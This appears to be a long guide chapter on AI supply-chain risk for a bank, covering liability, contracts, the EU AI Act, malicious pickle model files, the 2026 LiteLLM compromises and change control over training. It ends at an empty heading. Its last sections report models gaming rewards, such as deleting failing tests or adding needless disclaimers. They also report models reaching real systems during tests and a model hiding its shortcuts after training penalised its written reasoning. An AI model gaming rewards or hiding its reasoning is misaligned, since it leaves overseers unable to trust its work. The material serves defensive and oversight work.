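When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. This is a long-standing problem in ethics and law, known as the problem of many hands. Cobbe and colleagues argue that AI supply chains make it harder, because the people involved work for separate organisations, each of which controls its own part. They call the limit of what a firm can see along the chain its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away.

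This makes risk assessment difficult, because it requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it. The laboratory knows a good deal about the model's training but can't foresee every use its customers will find for it, and the bank, which knows its own customers, doesn't know how the model was trained. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no firm knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably. They argue this from law and from how cloud services work, and did not measure how often it happens.

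Contracts can also assign responsibility to the wrong party. Under European data protection law, the firm that decides how and why to use personal data is the controller and has most of the duties, while a firm that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI providers typically describe themselves as processors in their service agreements, even when they use customers' data to improve their own products. The EU's highest court has repeatedly held that the facts outweigh the contract in deciding a firm's role. But this helps the bank only if someone brings a case or persuades a regulator to investigate.

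Even people who could find out more may think it isn't their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI systems could do harm, but usually thought that preventing it was the job of someone earlier or later in the chain. One engineer, who had built machine translation demonstrations from existing components, did not take full responsibility for the underlying software framework because others had made it. He thought the client who put the service into use had final responsibility for biased translations.

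Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, dividing software into parts so that engineers can work on one part without knowing the details of the others. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it encourages engineers to treat anything outside their part as someone else's concern. Job descriptions reinforce the habit. One interviewee had no work time set aside to think about responsible AI, and none of his superiors had asked him to.

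The interviews concerned social harms such as bias and military use, not wrong refund deadlines, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own contacts. The bank's case still fits the pattern. The labelling firm followed the contractor's instructions, the contractor relied on the labels, and the bank trusted the contractor. A complete bill of materials would not have changed this, because each firm could have read it and still concluded that someone else would check.

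Interviewees did, however, pay more attention to harm when they knew their customers or feared for their own reputation. One company let users download its framework either anonymously or by giving an email address, and an interviewee preferred the second option because the company could then contact its users. The bank can therefore register with its suppliers wherever possible, and bring the contractor and the labelling firm into the same meeting before fine-tuning starts.

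*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes that lawmakers divide responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The same criteria work for the bank's two gaps. Only the bank knows its current refund rules, so it should compare a sample of the labels with them before each round of fine-tuning, and the contractor should have any errors the bank finds corrected. In the case of the frozen card, only the bank knows which versions of the model and the connecting software it runs together, so its application engineer should test the pair whenever either changes.

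The bank should be responsible to customers for everything the assistant does, because its name is on the assistant and customers shouldn't have to work out which supplier misled them. But this rule doesn't help the bank prevent mistakes in work it can't see. For that, it needs its suppliers' agreement.

### What to put in the contract

The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to write security requirements into their contracts, set out who is responsible for what, and make sure suppliers report weaknesses and incidents as soon as they discover them. It advises applying this to the suppliers' own suppliers too. For the bank, this advice leads to four kinds of contract term.

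The bank first needs notice of changes, because it can't test a change it doesn't know about. The contract might require a supplier to give 30 days' notice before changing a model, a message format, a subcontractor or the place where it stores data, and to keep the old version of a model or format available for 90 days afterwards. The contract should define a change by its possible effect on the bank, since a supplier may regard a new safety filter as routine maintenance.

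Audit rights let the bank see evidence instead of relying on assurances. The bank would want the contractor's labelling instructions, a random sample of labels and a record of who had access to the conversations. A right to inspect is of little use if nobody at the bank has the time and skill to exercise it, so a right to check 200 labelled conversations every quarter may do more good than a broad right that the bank never uses.

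Security duties should be specific enough to check. The contractor could promise to let only named staff access the conversations, remove account numbers before sharing the conversations with the labelling firm, and delete its copies within 30 days of delivery. It must also impose the same duties on the labelling firm, because the bank has no contract with that firm and can't enforce them directly.

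An incident notice clause needs a deadline, a named contact and a broad definition of an incident. If the contract mentions only leaks of personal data, the contractor doesn't have to report 2,000 faulty labels. The bank might ask for a first warning within 24 hours of suspecting an incident, even if the supplier doesn't yet know the cause.

Whether the bank can get these terms depends on how much each supplier needs its business. Suppose it pays the laboratory and the contractor €200,000 a year each. That is 10% of the revenue of a contractor that earns €2 million, but 0.001% of the revenue of a laboratory that earns €20 billion. The contractor will negotiate, but the laboratory will probably offer only its standard terms. Cobbe and colleagues describe this imbalance as typical of AI services. Large providers depend very little on any one customer, so they can offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts,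 reserve the right to change or withdraw the service, and disclaim liability for what happens when customers use it. The volunteers who maintain the connecting software have no contract with the bank.

A small buyer can still partly protect itself by keeping to a fixed model version, subscribing to the laboratory's change notices, running its own tests on a schedule and sending the laboratory as little customer data as possible. It may also get better terms by buying through a larger company or together with other banks. It could also change vendors. In the survey by Plexal and the Oxford centre, 28% of participants, or about five people, said their organisation had done so because of problems with trust or compliance. If none of this is possible, the map should record that the bank has accepted the risk and which manager accepted it.

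### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

Legislation can give a small buyer rights that it could not negotiate. The EU AI Act puts most duties on an AI system's provider, which is roughly the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. The bank had its assistant built and runs it under its own name, so it is probably the provider already. An assistant that only answers questions about cards and fees would not normally be high-risk, but it would become so if the bank used it to judge who should get a loan.

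Article 25 covers cases in which the provider's duties pass from one company to another. A company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one that is already on the market, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case would apply to a bank that bought a finished assistant from a vendor and began using it to assess loan applications. The vendor would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would still have to cooperate with the bank and give it the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly stated that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

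Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its components, tools and services. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the bank's assistant became high-risk, the bank could insist on an agreement with the laboratory and the contractor, but not with the volunteers behind the connecting software. The bank would still have to test for itself whether the model and that software work together.

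Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act for making companies far down the chain, rather than the developer, responsible for how a model was trained, which those companies can neither see nor change. The duties to cooperate and to sign agreements address part of that criticism. But a vendor can avoid the duty to cooperate by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms, and the bank would then have to meet the provider's duties without the vendor's help.

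Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 25 and most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission later proposed a delay, to December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. Negotiations were still under way when the software vendor Kognitos described the proposal in 2026, so a company should check the date in the current text of the Act. A three-year contract to supply a high-risk system, signed in December 2026, should include the Article 25 terms from the start, because the duties would apply for about two of its three years even with a delay to December 2027.

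## Checking third-party models and software

The bank has no contract with the volunteers who maintain its connecting software, so nobody has to warn it when that software changes. It therefore has to check the software it installs and any model it downloads from a public site. Either can run code on the bank's computers with the same access as the bank's own programs, which may include access to passwords and customer records. A bill of materials lists such components but doesn't show whether they are safe. To guard against unsafe components, the bank can choose a safe file format, scan the files, keep to a fixed version, and verify signatures and build records. Each check covers a different risk, and in 2026 attackers published malicious packages that would have passed some of them.

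### Why loading a model can run code

Suppose the bank wants a small model that sorts customers' messages by mood, so that staff can answer the angriest people first. An engineer finds one on Hugging Face and loads it to try it out. If the file is in an unsafe format, just loading it may send the bank's passwords to a stranger.

A trained model consists mostly of long tables of numbers. Many developers save these tables with pickle, a format built into the programming language Python and used by PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning libraries. Pickle can store almost any object that a program has in memory, not only numbers. It does this by saving instructions for rebuilding the object, some of which call Python functions. In a harmless file, the function might create an empty table of the right size. But whoever makes the file chooses the function, and could choose one that copies files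 or contacts another computer.

Python calls the function during loading, before the model processes any messages. Testing the model's answers won't reveal the problem, because the model may still sort messages correctly.

Safetensors, a file format from Hugging Face, stores a model's numbers without any instructions to run. Each file has a short header that gives the name, size and number type of each table, followed by the numbers. The loading program only copies the numbers into memory, so an attacker has no function call to exploit. Recent versions of PyTorch reduce the risk from pickle files by accepting them, by default, only if the functions they call are on an approved list, although developers can switch this protection off.

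A safer format still leaves other routes of attack open. Some models need extra Python code from their publisher, and that code can do anything. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier research on malicious configuration files, which run code during loading even though the model file is clean, and on backdoors in the model's own calculations. The format also doesn't prevent poisoning. If someone has trained a fraud-detection model to ignore a certain kind of theft, it will still ignore that theft when saved in safetensors.

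### Scanning and pinning

A scanner reads a model file without loading it and checks for function calls and other features it flags as dangerous. Hugging Face displays the results of several scanners, so the bank's engineer can see them before downloading anything. A clean result means only that the scanner found none of these features. Nguyen and colleagues note that researchers have hidden malicious pickle code from PickleScan, a common scanner.

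Pinning means telling the installer to fetch one particular version of a component. Without a pin, the installer usually fetches the newest version, so a malicious release can reach every unpinned user the next time they install or rebuild their software. A pin ensures that the bank gets the same component each time, but it doesn't ensure that the component is safe.

Pinning a version label is also not always enough, because publishers can attach an existing label to different code. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes how the group moved 75 of the 76 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. A project that had pinned one of those labels would still have run the malicious code, but pinning the hash would have kept it safe, since altered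 code has a different hash. A publisher on Hugging Face can similarly replace the files under an existing model name, so the engineer should pin the exact revision as well as the name.

A pinned component doesn't receive security fixes until someone updates the pin. This problem may be especially common with models. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed the models they used in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next (14%), about a third as often as they changed ordinary software libraries. They also tended to add new models without removing old ones. A model pinned for a trial could therefore still be running years later, unless each pin has an owner and a review date.

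### Signatures and attestations

A publisher signs a file by using a secret key to calculate a code from it. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. The signature doesn't show whether the file is harmless, or whether the person who used the key was authorised to use it.

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone built a piece of software or a model. For a software package, it typically names the repository the code came from and the system that built the package. The build system usually creates the attestation automatically. An attacker who has stolen only the password for uploading packages can't produce a valid attestation, but one who controls the build system can.

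These checks work only if the person installing the component performs them. Many installation tools accept unsigned packages, and a developer who has never looked for a signature won't notice that it is missing.

### 16,977 flagged models

The best evidence on whether developers check models comes from an October 2026 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. They started with the security company Protect AI's public database of scans of Hugging Face models. In January 2026, the database listed 16,977 models with at least one of three kinds of problem: code that runs during loading, backdoors in the model's structure, and unsafe operations while the model is in use.

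The researchers searched public code on GitHub for the exact name of each model. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one project, and more than 21,000 mentions in over 5,000 repositories. They also found 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, 185 software packages, and more than 1,200 public applications on Hugging Face.

One of the flagged models classifies the sentiment of a text, which is the job the bank has in mind. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and the scanner flagged it because its pickle file could run code. The researchers found it in 449 repositories, five of which also distribute ready-to-run software that contains it. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and some of these inherited the unsafe format.

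In the second part of the study, the researchers examined how developers use the flagged models. They narrowed the code to 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests. They replaced every flagged model's name with the same placeholder, converted each file into a graph of how data and decisions pass through the program, and used an algorithm to find structures that recurred around the placeholder. In the simplest pattern, the name goes straight into a loading function. In others, it first passes through a variable or another function, or the program loads the model only under certain conditions. No pattern included a check on the model's origin or a step to make the file safe. Developers often relied on the loading library's default settings or switched off its protections.

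A flag shows that a scanner found something it treats as dangerous, not that anyone put it there on purpose or that it has done harm. An honest developer who saved a model in an unusual way may get the same flag as an attacker. A mention on GitHub doesn't prove that anyone is running the model either, because a search for exact names can also turn up abandoned student projects, comments and lists of models to avoid. Hugging Face's main loading library uses a safetensors copy by default if the publisher provides one, in which case a dangerous pickle file next to it does nothing. On the other hand, the search couldn't cover companies' private code, and scanners miss some malicious models. The 22.1% is the share of flagged models that somebody mentions in public code, and the share that puts anyone at risk could be much smaller.

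The missing checks are the more worrying result, although this evidence also has limits. The algorithm looks for common structures, so it could overlook a check that only a few projects perform. The 817 repositories are fewer than one in six of those that mention a flagged model. Some companies may also vet models before their developers can use them, which would leave no trace in the code. Still, a manager shouldn't assume that developers check models unless someone has told them to. The bank can easily repeat the first part of the study by searching its own code for the names of flagged models. For each one it finds, an engineer should find out which file the program loads and whether a safer copy exists.

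### LiteLLM in March 2026

The bank's connecting software does much the same job as LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many AI providers. A gateway is a valuable target because it often runs where the keys to all those providers are stored. Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, and weak processes played a large part both times.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, give its account of the first attack in *Security Townhall Updates*. LiteLLM's automated pipeline tested each new version and published it on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. One step used Trivy to look for security flaws. The company had not pinned Trivy, so a compromised copy could enter the pipeline unnoticed. All the steps shared one environment, which also held the permanent credentials for publishing releases, so Trivy could read those credentials even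 though it only needed to read code. According to Boost Security, the security-testing job had access to more than 230 secrets.

On 24 March, the attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says initial evidence suggested that the attackers had bypassed the official pipeline and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. The packages collected passwords and keys from the computers where people installed them. In the second version, the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

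The route through Trivy is likely but unproven. Boost Security inspected a sample of the pipeline's logs from 19 to 24 March and found only the clean version of Trivy. It suggested that another job or a developer's own computer might have fetched the malicious one. Pinning Trivy in the pipeline takes almost no effort, but it wouldn't have protected a developer's computer. Replacing the permanent publishing credentials with ones that expire within minutes would have made stolen copies nearly useless, wherever they were stolen from. PyPI offers such credentials to projects that register their build system, and LiteLLM began switching to them after the attack. It also began running security scans separately from publishing.

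The company says the packages were online for about 40 minutes. According to a maintainer, users of LiteLLM's Docker images (ready-to-run bundles of the software) were unaffected because those images pinned their dependencies. Other users had trouble finding out what was happening. A researcher posted a public warning on the project's GitHub page, but the attackers closed it 61 minutes later from the chief executive's account. Automated comments then filled the discussion, and Boost Security classed 293 of the 334 comments as noise. A company that depends on open-source software should therefore also follow a source of warnings that the project doesn't control.

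The releases exposed a great deal of data in 40 minutes. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm obtained 153 gigabytes of stolen data. The firm linked the data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. A company's presence in the data doesn't prove that anyone later broke into its systems, but the company should still replace the credentials concerned.

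### LiteLLM in October 2026

According to the project's own analysis, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the second attack began with a mistake on 27 May, when someone at the company published a configuration file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff quickly spotted the error, overwrote the file and identified which keys they had to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

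The key gave access to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system on which AI agents write changes to the company's code and submit them for review. Dholakia and Jaffer wrote that, three weeks after work on the agent began, it was doing about 30% of the engineering requests that people would otherwise have handled. The agent needed permission to propose changes on GitHub, so the company gave the platform a token (a string that a program presents instead of a password) from the account that owned its GitHub organisation. GitHub treated the token as having already passed two-step login, so it didn't require further confirmation, even for sensitive actions.

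On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, an intruder used the master key to enter the platform and take the owner's token. The intruder then collected two engineers' tokens by running jobs in the company's internal repositories. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the intruder deleted two of these job runs minutes later.

On 21 October, the intruder tried to make the release system fetch its code from a lookalike repository called "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the real "BerriAI/litellm". The approval rules blocked the change until the intruder used the owner's token to switch them off. A release normally also needed approval from a special account that worked only on a physical device in the company's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve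 a release. The intruder had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the malicious release and the other to approve it.

| Link in the chain | Process failure | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The master key appears in a public repository | Nothing stops a file that contains a key | An automatic check that rejects such files before publication |
| The key keeps working | Nobody confirms the revocation | A colleague tries the old key and records that it fails |
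| The Agent Platform holds the owner's token | An experimental tool has far more access than it needs | A separate account that can only propose changes |
| Jobs in internal repositories collect more tokens | Unreviewed code can run with access to secrets | Releasing secrets only to approved jobs |
| The intruder switches off the approval rules | One account can remove a safeguard without a second person | An immediate alert to someone else, and a pause on releases until that person responds |
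| Two stolen identities publish the release | The company drops the office device to save time | Keeping the device, or adding a second approver whose credentials are stored elsewhere |

Revoking the master key would have been the easiest remedy. It would have taken a few minutes, and doing it on any of the first 135 days after the leak would have closed this route completely. Limiting the platform's token comes next, because it would also have contained the damage from unnoticed leaks.

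Jensen and Wang point out that if the release rule hadn't already been relaxed, anyone with the owner's token could have relaxed or removed it. They think the intruder used the engineers' identities to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The old rule might therefore have made the attack easier to spot, but it couldn't have stopped someone who could remove it. To stop such an intruder, the company would have to require a second person's consent for any change to the rule, even by the owner.

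On the day of the attack, the company suspected that the intruder had got in through a recently patched software flaw, as Help Net Security reported. That was wrong, and two days later the company had traced the intrusion to the leaked key. By 23 October nobody had established a link to the March attack, according to Ankura (2026).

The company had 147 days to revoke the leaked key before the malicious release, which was on PyPI for only 104 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06, but the company became aware of it only shortly before 13:00. The Docker images stayed up for about two and a half hours, partly because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. During that time, Docker users who asked for the version labelled "main-stable" received the malicious build, even though the label suggests a tested release.

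*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports an estimate by the security company Wiz that the malicious version was downloaded about 49,000 times. Socket, another security company, puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 23 million a week. At an even pace, that would be about 237,000 in 104 minutes, so roughly one download in five was of the malicious version. Most of the others probably requested an older version, which suggests that pinning protected many users. The one-in-five figure is only a rough estimate, because downloads vary through the day and automated systems may fetch the same package many times.

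About four and a half hours after the upload, the thieves were already testing stolen credentials for Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the accounts could use. To protect itself, an affected company therefore had to delete the package and replace every credential the package could have read, ideally within those first few hours.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

Checking where a package came from could have exposed the March releases of LiteLLM, which attackers had uploaded outside the project's pipeline. Boost Security found no matching releases on GitHub. A user who required a valid attestation from LiteLLM's build system would have rejected the March releases, but this was practical only if the project normally supplied attestations.

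In October, checking the signature would not have exposed the malicious version of LiteLLM. The project says its own pipeline "built, signed and published" that version, so the signature was genuine and the intruder didn't have to steal the signing key. In November, the project replaced its stored key with short-lived credentials for signing releases, which leaves one fewer key to steal. But if an intruder can start a release through the real pipeline, it will still be signed.

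The build records for the October Docker image listed "Berri-AI/litellm" as the source of the code, according to Help Net Security. Few people would notice the extra hyphen, but a program that compared the name with the correct one would have rejected the image. To verify an attestation, the user therefore has to specify in advance which repository and build system are acceptable and have a program check the attestation against them, as well as confirming that the signature is valid.

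Checking attestations can still miss malware, because an attestation records how a package was built but can't show that nobody tampered with the build process beforehand. In May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a family of open-source packages for building web applications. The malicious packages carried valid attestations because TanStack's genuine build system had produced them. A user who checked which system had built the packages would have correctly confirmed that it was TanStack's and still installed malware.

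The compromise reached two AI developers, OpenAI and Mistral. According to a LiteLLM notice, the wider campaign included more than 170 malicious packages on npm, the main index for JavaScript software, and two on PyPI, one of which was Mistral's own Python package. LiteLLM's users were safe because LiteLLM contacts Mistral's service directly and never installs that package, which in this case protected them better than an attestation could have.

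Attestations are still worth requiring. They force attackers to take over a build system when a stolen password might otherwise be enough, and they help investigators trace where releases came from. But an attestation doesn't show how well a project guards its build system. The bank can ask a commercial supplier who can start a release and who can change the release rules. For a volunteer project, it may have to look for published security policies and accept some doubt.

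### A routine for the bank

The bank can avoid most of this trouble by waiting seven days before installing a new release, which gives others time to find and remove malicious versions. All three malicious LiteLLM releases disappeared from PyPI on the day they were published, so the bank would not have installed any of them. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff said LiteLLM would also wait before upgrading to new versions of its dependencies.

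Even if every business waited to install new releases, security researchers can still find malware in them, because they examine releases without running them in a live business. One researcher reported the October attack 27 minutes after publication. But waiting is risky when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. The bank should allow exceptions for urgent fixes, with a second engineer confirming from a source outside the project that the flaw is real. Otherwise, an attacker could get past the delay by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix.

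The bank can keep approved components in an internal store and let its systems install only from there. Before adding a package, an engineer records its hash and has a program check any attestation against the expected repository and build system. For a model, the engineer chooses a safetensors file and pins the exact revision. If the model needs Python code from its publisher, someone has to read that code first. Engineers should first test a component on a computer with no credentials and no connection to the internet or the bank's other systems, so that hidden code cannot steal credentials or send data out.

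None of these steps would reliably catch an attacker who hides malicious code for months, so the bank should also limit what each component can reach. Its connecting software needs a key to the laboratory's model and permission to freeze cards, but not the password to the full customer database or the credentials for publishing the bank's own software. If the connecting software turned out to be malicious, the bank would have to replace the laboratory key and check recent card freezes, but the attacker would not have the customer database.

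## Controlling changes to data, training and live models

A company can damage its AI systems through its own changes as well as through its suppliers' software. Software teams have long managed this risk with change review, in which a colleague reads each edit and automatic tests check that the program still works before the edit goes live. Change review works less well for machine learning because a model's behaviour depends on its training data and how developers score its answers, as well as on code, so a reviewer who reads every line of a change may still not know what the model will learn from it.

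### Why reviewing the code is not enough

If the bank's refund program allows claims for 30 days, a reviewer can find that number in the code, and a test can confirm that the program rejects a claim on day 31. The bank's fraud model has no line of code that states its rule, so the engineers can find out what rule it has learned only by training and testing it.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues (2015) described the consequences as technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts that developers take to get software working quickly. They argued that useful machine learning systems are easy to build but expensive to maintain. One reason is that a model mixes all its inputs together, so "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose the fraud model uses the amount, the time and the type of shop, and the bank introduces more detailed shop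 codes. Training then adjusts the weight of all three inputs, so the model may start to treat night-time payments differently even though nobody changed the time data.

Other risks in the paper come from the systems and data around the model. The loans department may use the fraud score without telling the fraud team, then get worse results after the team updates the model. The model can also distort its own future training data. When the bank declines a payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest, so the next training set partly reflects the old model's outputs. Changing a number in a settings file can alter the model's behaviour as much as changing the code, but may get no review.

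Two years later, Breck, Cai and colleagues (2017) drew on Google's experience with such systems to list 28 tests and monitoring needs in *The ML Test Score*. They acknowledged that specific tests are hard to write when nobody can say in advance exactly what a model should predict. Many of their tests therefore concern the data, the training process and the running system. A team earns half a point for doing a test by hand and a full point for automating it. Its final score is the lowest of its totals in four areas, so good monitoring can't make up for unchecked data.

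Developers of language models now also have to control changes to system prompts and training environments. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, and a developer can rewrite it in a minute without retraining the model. A training environment is a task with an automatic score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many such tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

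A training environment might give the model a faulty program to repair and score it by how many of the program's tests pass. The model can repair the fault or delete the failing tests. Deleting them is an example of reward hacking, which means earning the training score without doing the task as intended. A reviewer who looks only for programming mistakes may approve the environment because its code runs perfectly. The problem is that the score doesn't fully measure what the developers want, and this may become visible only after the model has made thousands of attempts.

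### A procedure for changes

The bank first needs to keep versions of everything that can change a model's behaviour, including data, labels, training settings and system prompts. It records the hashes of the files that went into each model so that it can later rebuild the same training set. When the bank's engineer relabelled 900 fraud cases by mistake, comparing two stored versions would have revealed the difference within minutes. A developer that uses reinforcement learning should store each environment with its scoring program, because a small edit to the scoring can reward a different behaviour.

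Before anyone builds a dataset or an environment, its owner writes a short specification of what the model should learn, what counts as success, what the model may access and what information the scoring program receives. For the repair task, the specification might allow the model to edit the program but not the tests. The reviewer can then check the environment against the specification, and a program can enforce some of the rules, for instance by locking the test files.

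Someone other than its author reviews a training environment before any model trains on it. The reviewer reads the code, tries to get a full score without doing the task, and confirms that the task can be solved honestly. Training on an impossible task can reward only cheating, because a model has no other way to score.

After training, the bank tests for regressions, which are things the old model did well and the new one does badly. An overall score can hide them. Suppose the test set contains 50,000 payments, 200 of which follow the pattern of three tiny purchases and a large one, and the old model catches 180 of those. If the new model catches none, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.36 percentage points, and a small improvement elsewhere could offset that. The bank should therefore set a minimum detection rate for each important type of fraud. It should also put each test question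 to its assistant several times, because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

Next, the bank could release the new fraud model in stages, letting it decide 1% of payments at first and watching for problems before extending it. But if the bank handles 200,000 payments a day and the pattern occurs once in 10,000, a 1% trial will include only about one case every five days. For rare faults, it is better to run the new model on all payments in the background while the old one still makes the decisions. The bank would then see about 20 cases a day. It should continue the trial for at least as long as customers usually take to report a fraud, because until then it doesn't know which model was right.

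The bank also needs to be able to return to the old model. It has to keep that model together with the settings, prompt and data-preparation code it used, and practise the switch, because the old model may fail if somebody has changed the format of its inputs. Switching back doesn't undo the decisions the new model has already made, so the bank must find those separately and keep them out of the next training set.

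### When environments outpaced review at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a process for reviewing training environments but could not keep up with the number of new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this in unusual detail. The company published it on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had gained access to real computer systems during tests in an environment that an outside firm had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

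The first problem in the account arose in February, while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning. Staff noticed the model addressing remarks to "the reviewer" in its answers and code comments, even when a task mentioned no reviewer. It had learned the habit from environments whose instructions did mention one. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again. Review had failed to stop the faulty environments, but monitoring during training and the saved checkpoint limited the loss to three days of training.

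Anthropic began building tools to detect reward hacking with Claude Sonnet 3.7, where it noticed the problem only late in training. By 2026, an automated review covered all environments before and during training. But a person still had to judge each environment the review flagged, and by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

If a company produces 100 new environments a week and can review 80, its backlog grows by 20 a week. After half a year it has 520 unreviewed environments, and the owner of a new one has to wait six and a half weeks for a review or use it unreviewed. If the company stops producing environments for four weeks, its reviewers can clear 320, which is as many as built up over 16 weeks. But the backlog will start growing again unless the company speeds up its reviews or accepts fewer environments. Even a limit of 80 new environments a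 week would be too high if some fail and need a second review. If 10% fail once and pass the second time, 80 reviews a week are enough for only 72 new environments.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, because of the backlog and because it had discovered that some training had accidentally taken the model's written reasoning into account. The company traced this error to several misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time. During the freeze, a team rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, while environment owners tested and repaired their environments. Each repaired environment needed a new certificate before a model could train on it again. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification.

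During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks and misconfiguration. The figure covers all these problems, not just environments that taught the model to cheat. Many faulty environments had passed the earlier checks, and Anthropic says that some still do.

Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the mistake is easy to make when real faults are rare. Suppose an automated monitor checks 1,000 environments, ten of which are defective. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, or about 50. A reviewer then sees about 59 warnings, roughly 50 of them false, and may come to expect the next one to be false too. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing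 a warning and trying to make the monitors more precise. A company could also require a written reason and a second person's agreement for each dismissal, and re-examine some old dismissals every month.

After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks to add a monitor that can block escape attempts. At the end of August, some of those environments were still waiting for a manual review.

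### Training on written reasoning by accident

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is planning to cheat. This works only if the model has no incentive to hide its plans. If training penalises a model for writing "I'll just delete the tests", it may learn to delete them without writing that it will.

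Anthropic tries to keep written reasoning out of its scoring for this reason. Even so, the scoring had access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes (single attempts at a task), according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error of the same kind had also affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples. Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding the separate error.

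Redwood Research guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. It estimates that a few hours of work would have revealed the larger error, and that a couple of weeks would have been enough for a fairly reliable check. Redwood made these estimates from outside Anthropic, and it calls its account of the causes speculation. It also praises Anthropic for reporting the errors, and notes that Anthropic's case that the models were safe did not rely much on written reasoning.

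Google has measured the effects of such an accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's safety assessment of a new model in October. The assessment covers an earlier training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

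Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training, and that the number rose in line with those features, to 126. The shortcuts it didn't mention would then have increased from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A team that judged progress by the model's words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The direction of the effect is more convincing because Google compared it with a similar run whose scoring excluded the reasoning, where the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The result doesn't show how much damage Anthropic's errors did, since a penalty aimed at shortcuts may put more pressure on the reasoning than a general score that happens to include it.

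Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the report as saying that Google's policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors of written reasoning. An automatic test can prevent misconfigurations that such a policy can't. Redwood Research proposes taking a finished attempt, altering only the reasoning, and scoring it again. If the score changes by more than its normal random variation, the scoring program has access to the reasoning and the environment should not be used.

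### What a random sample can find

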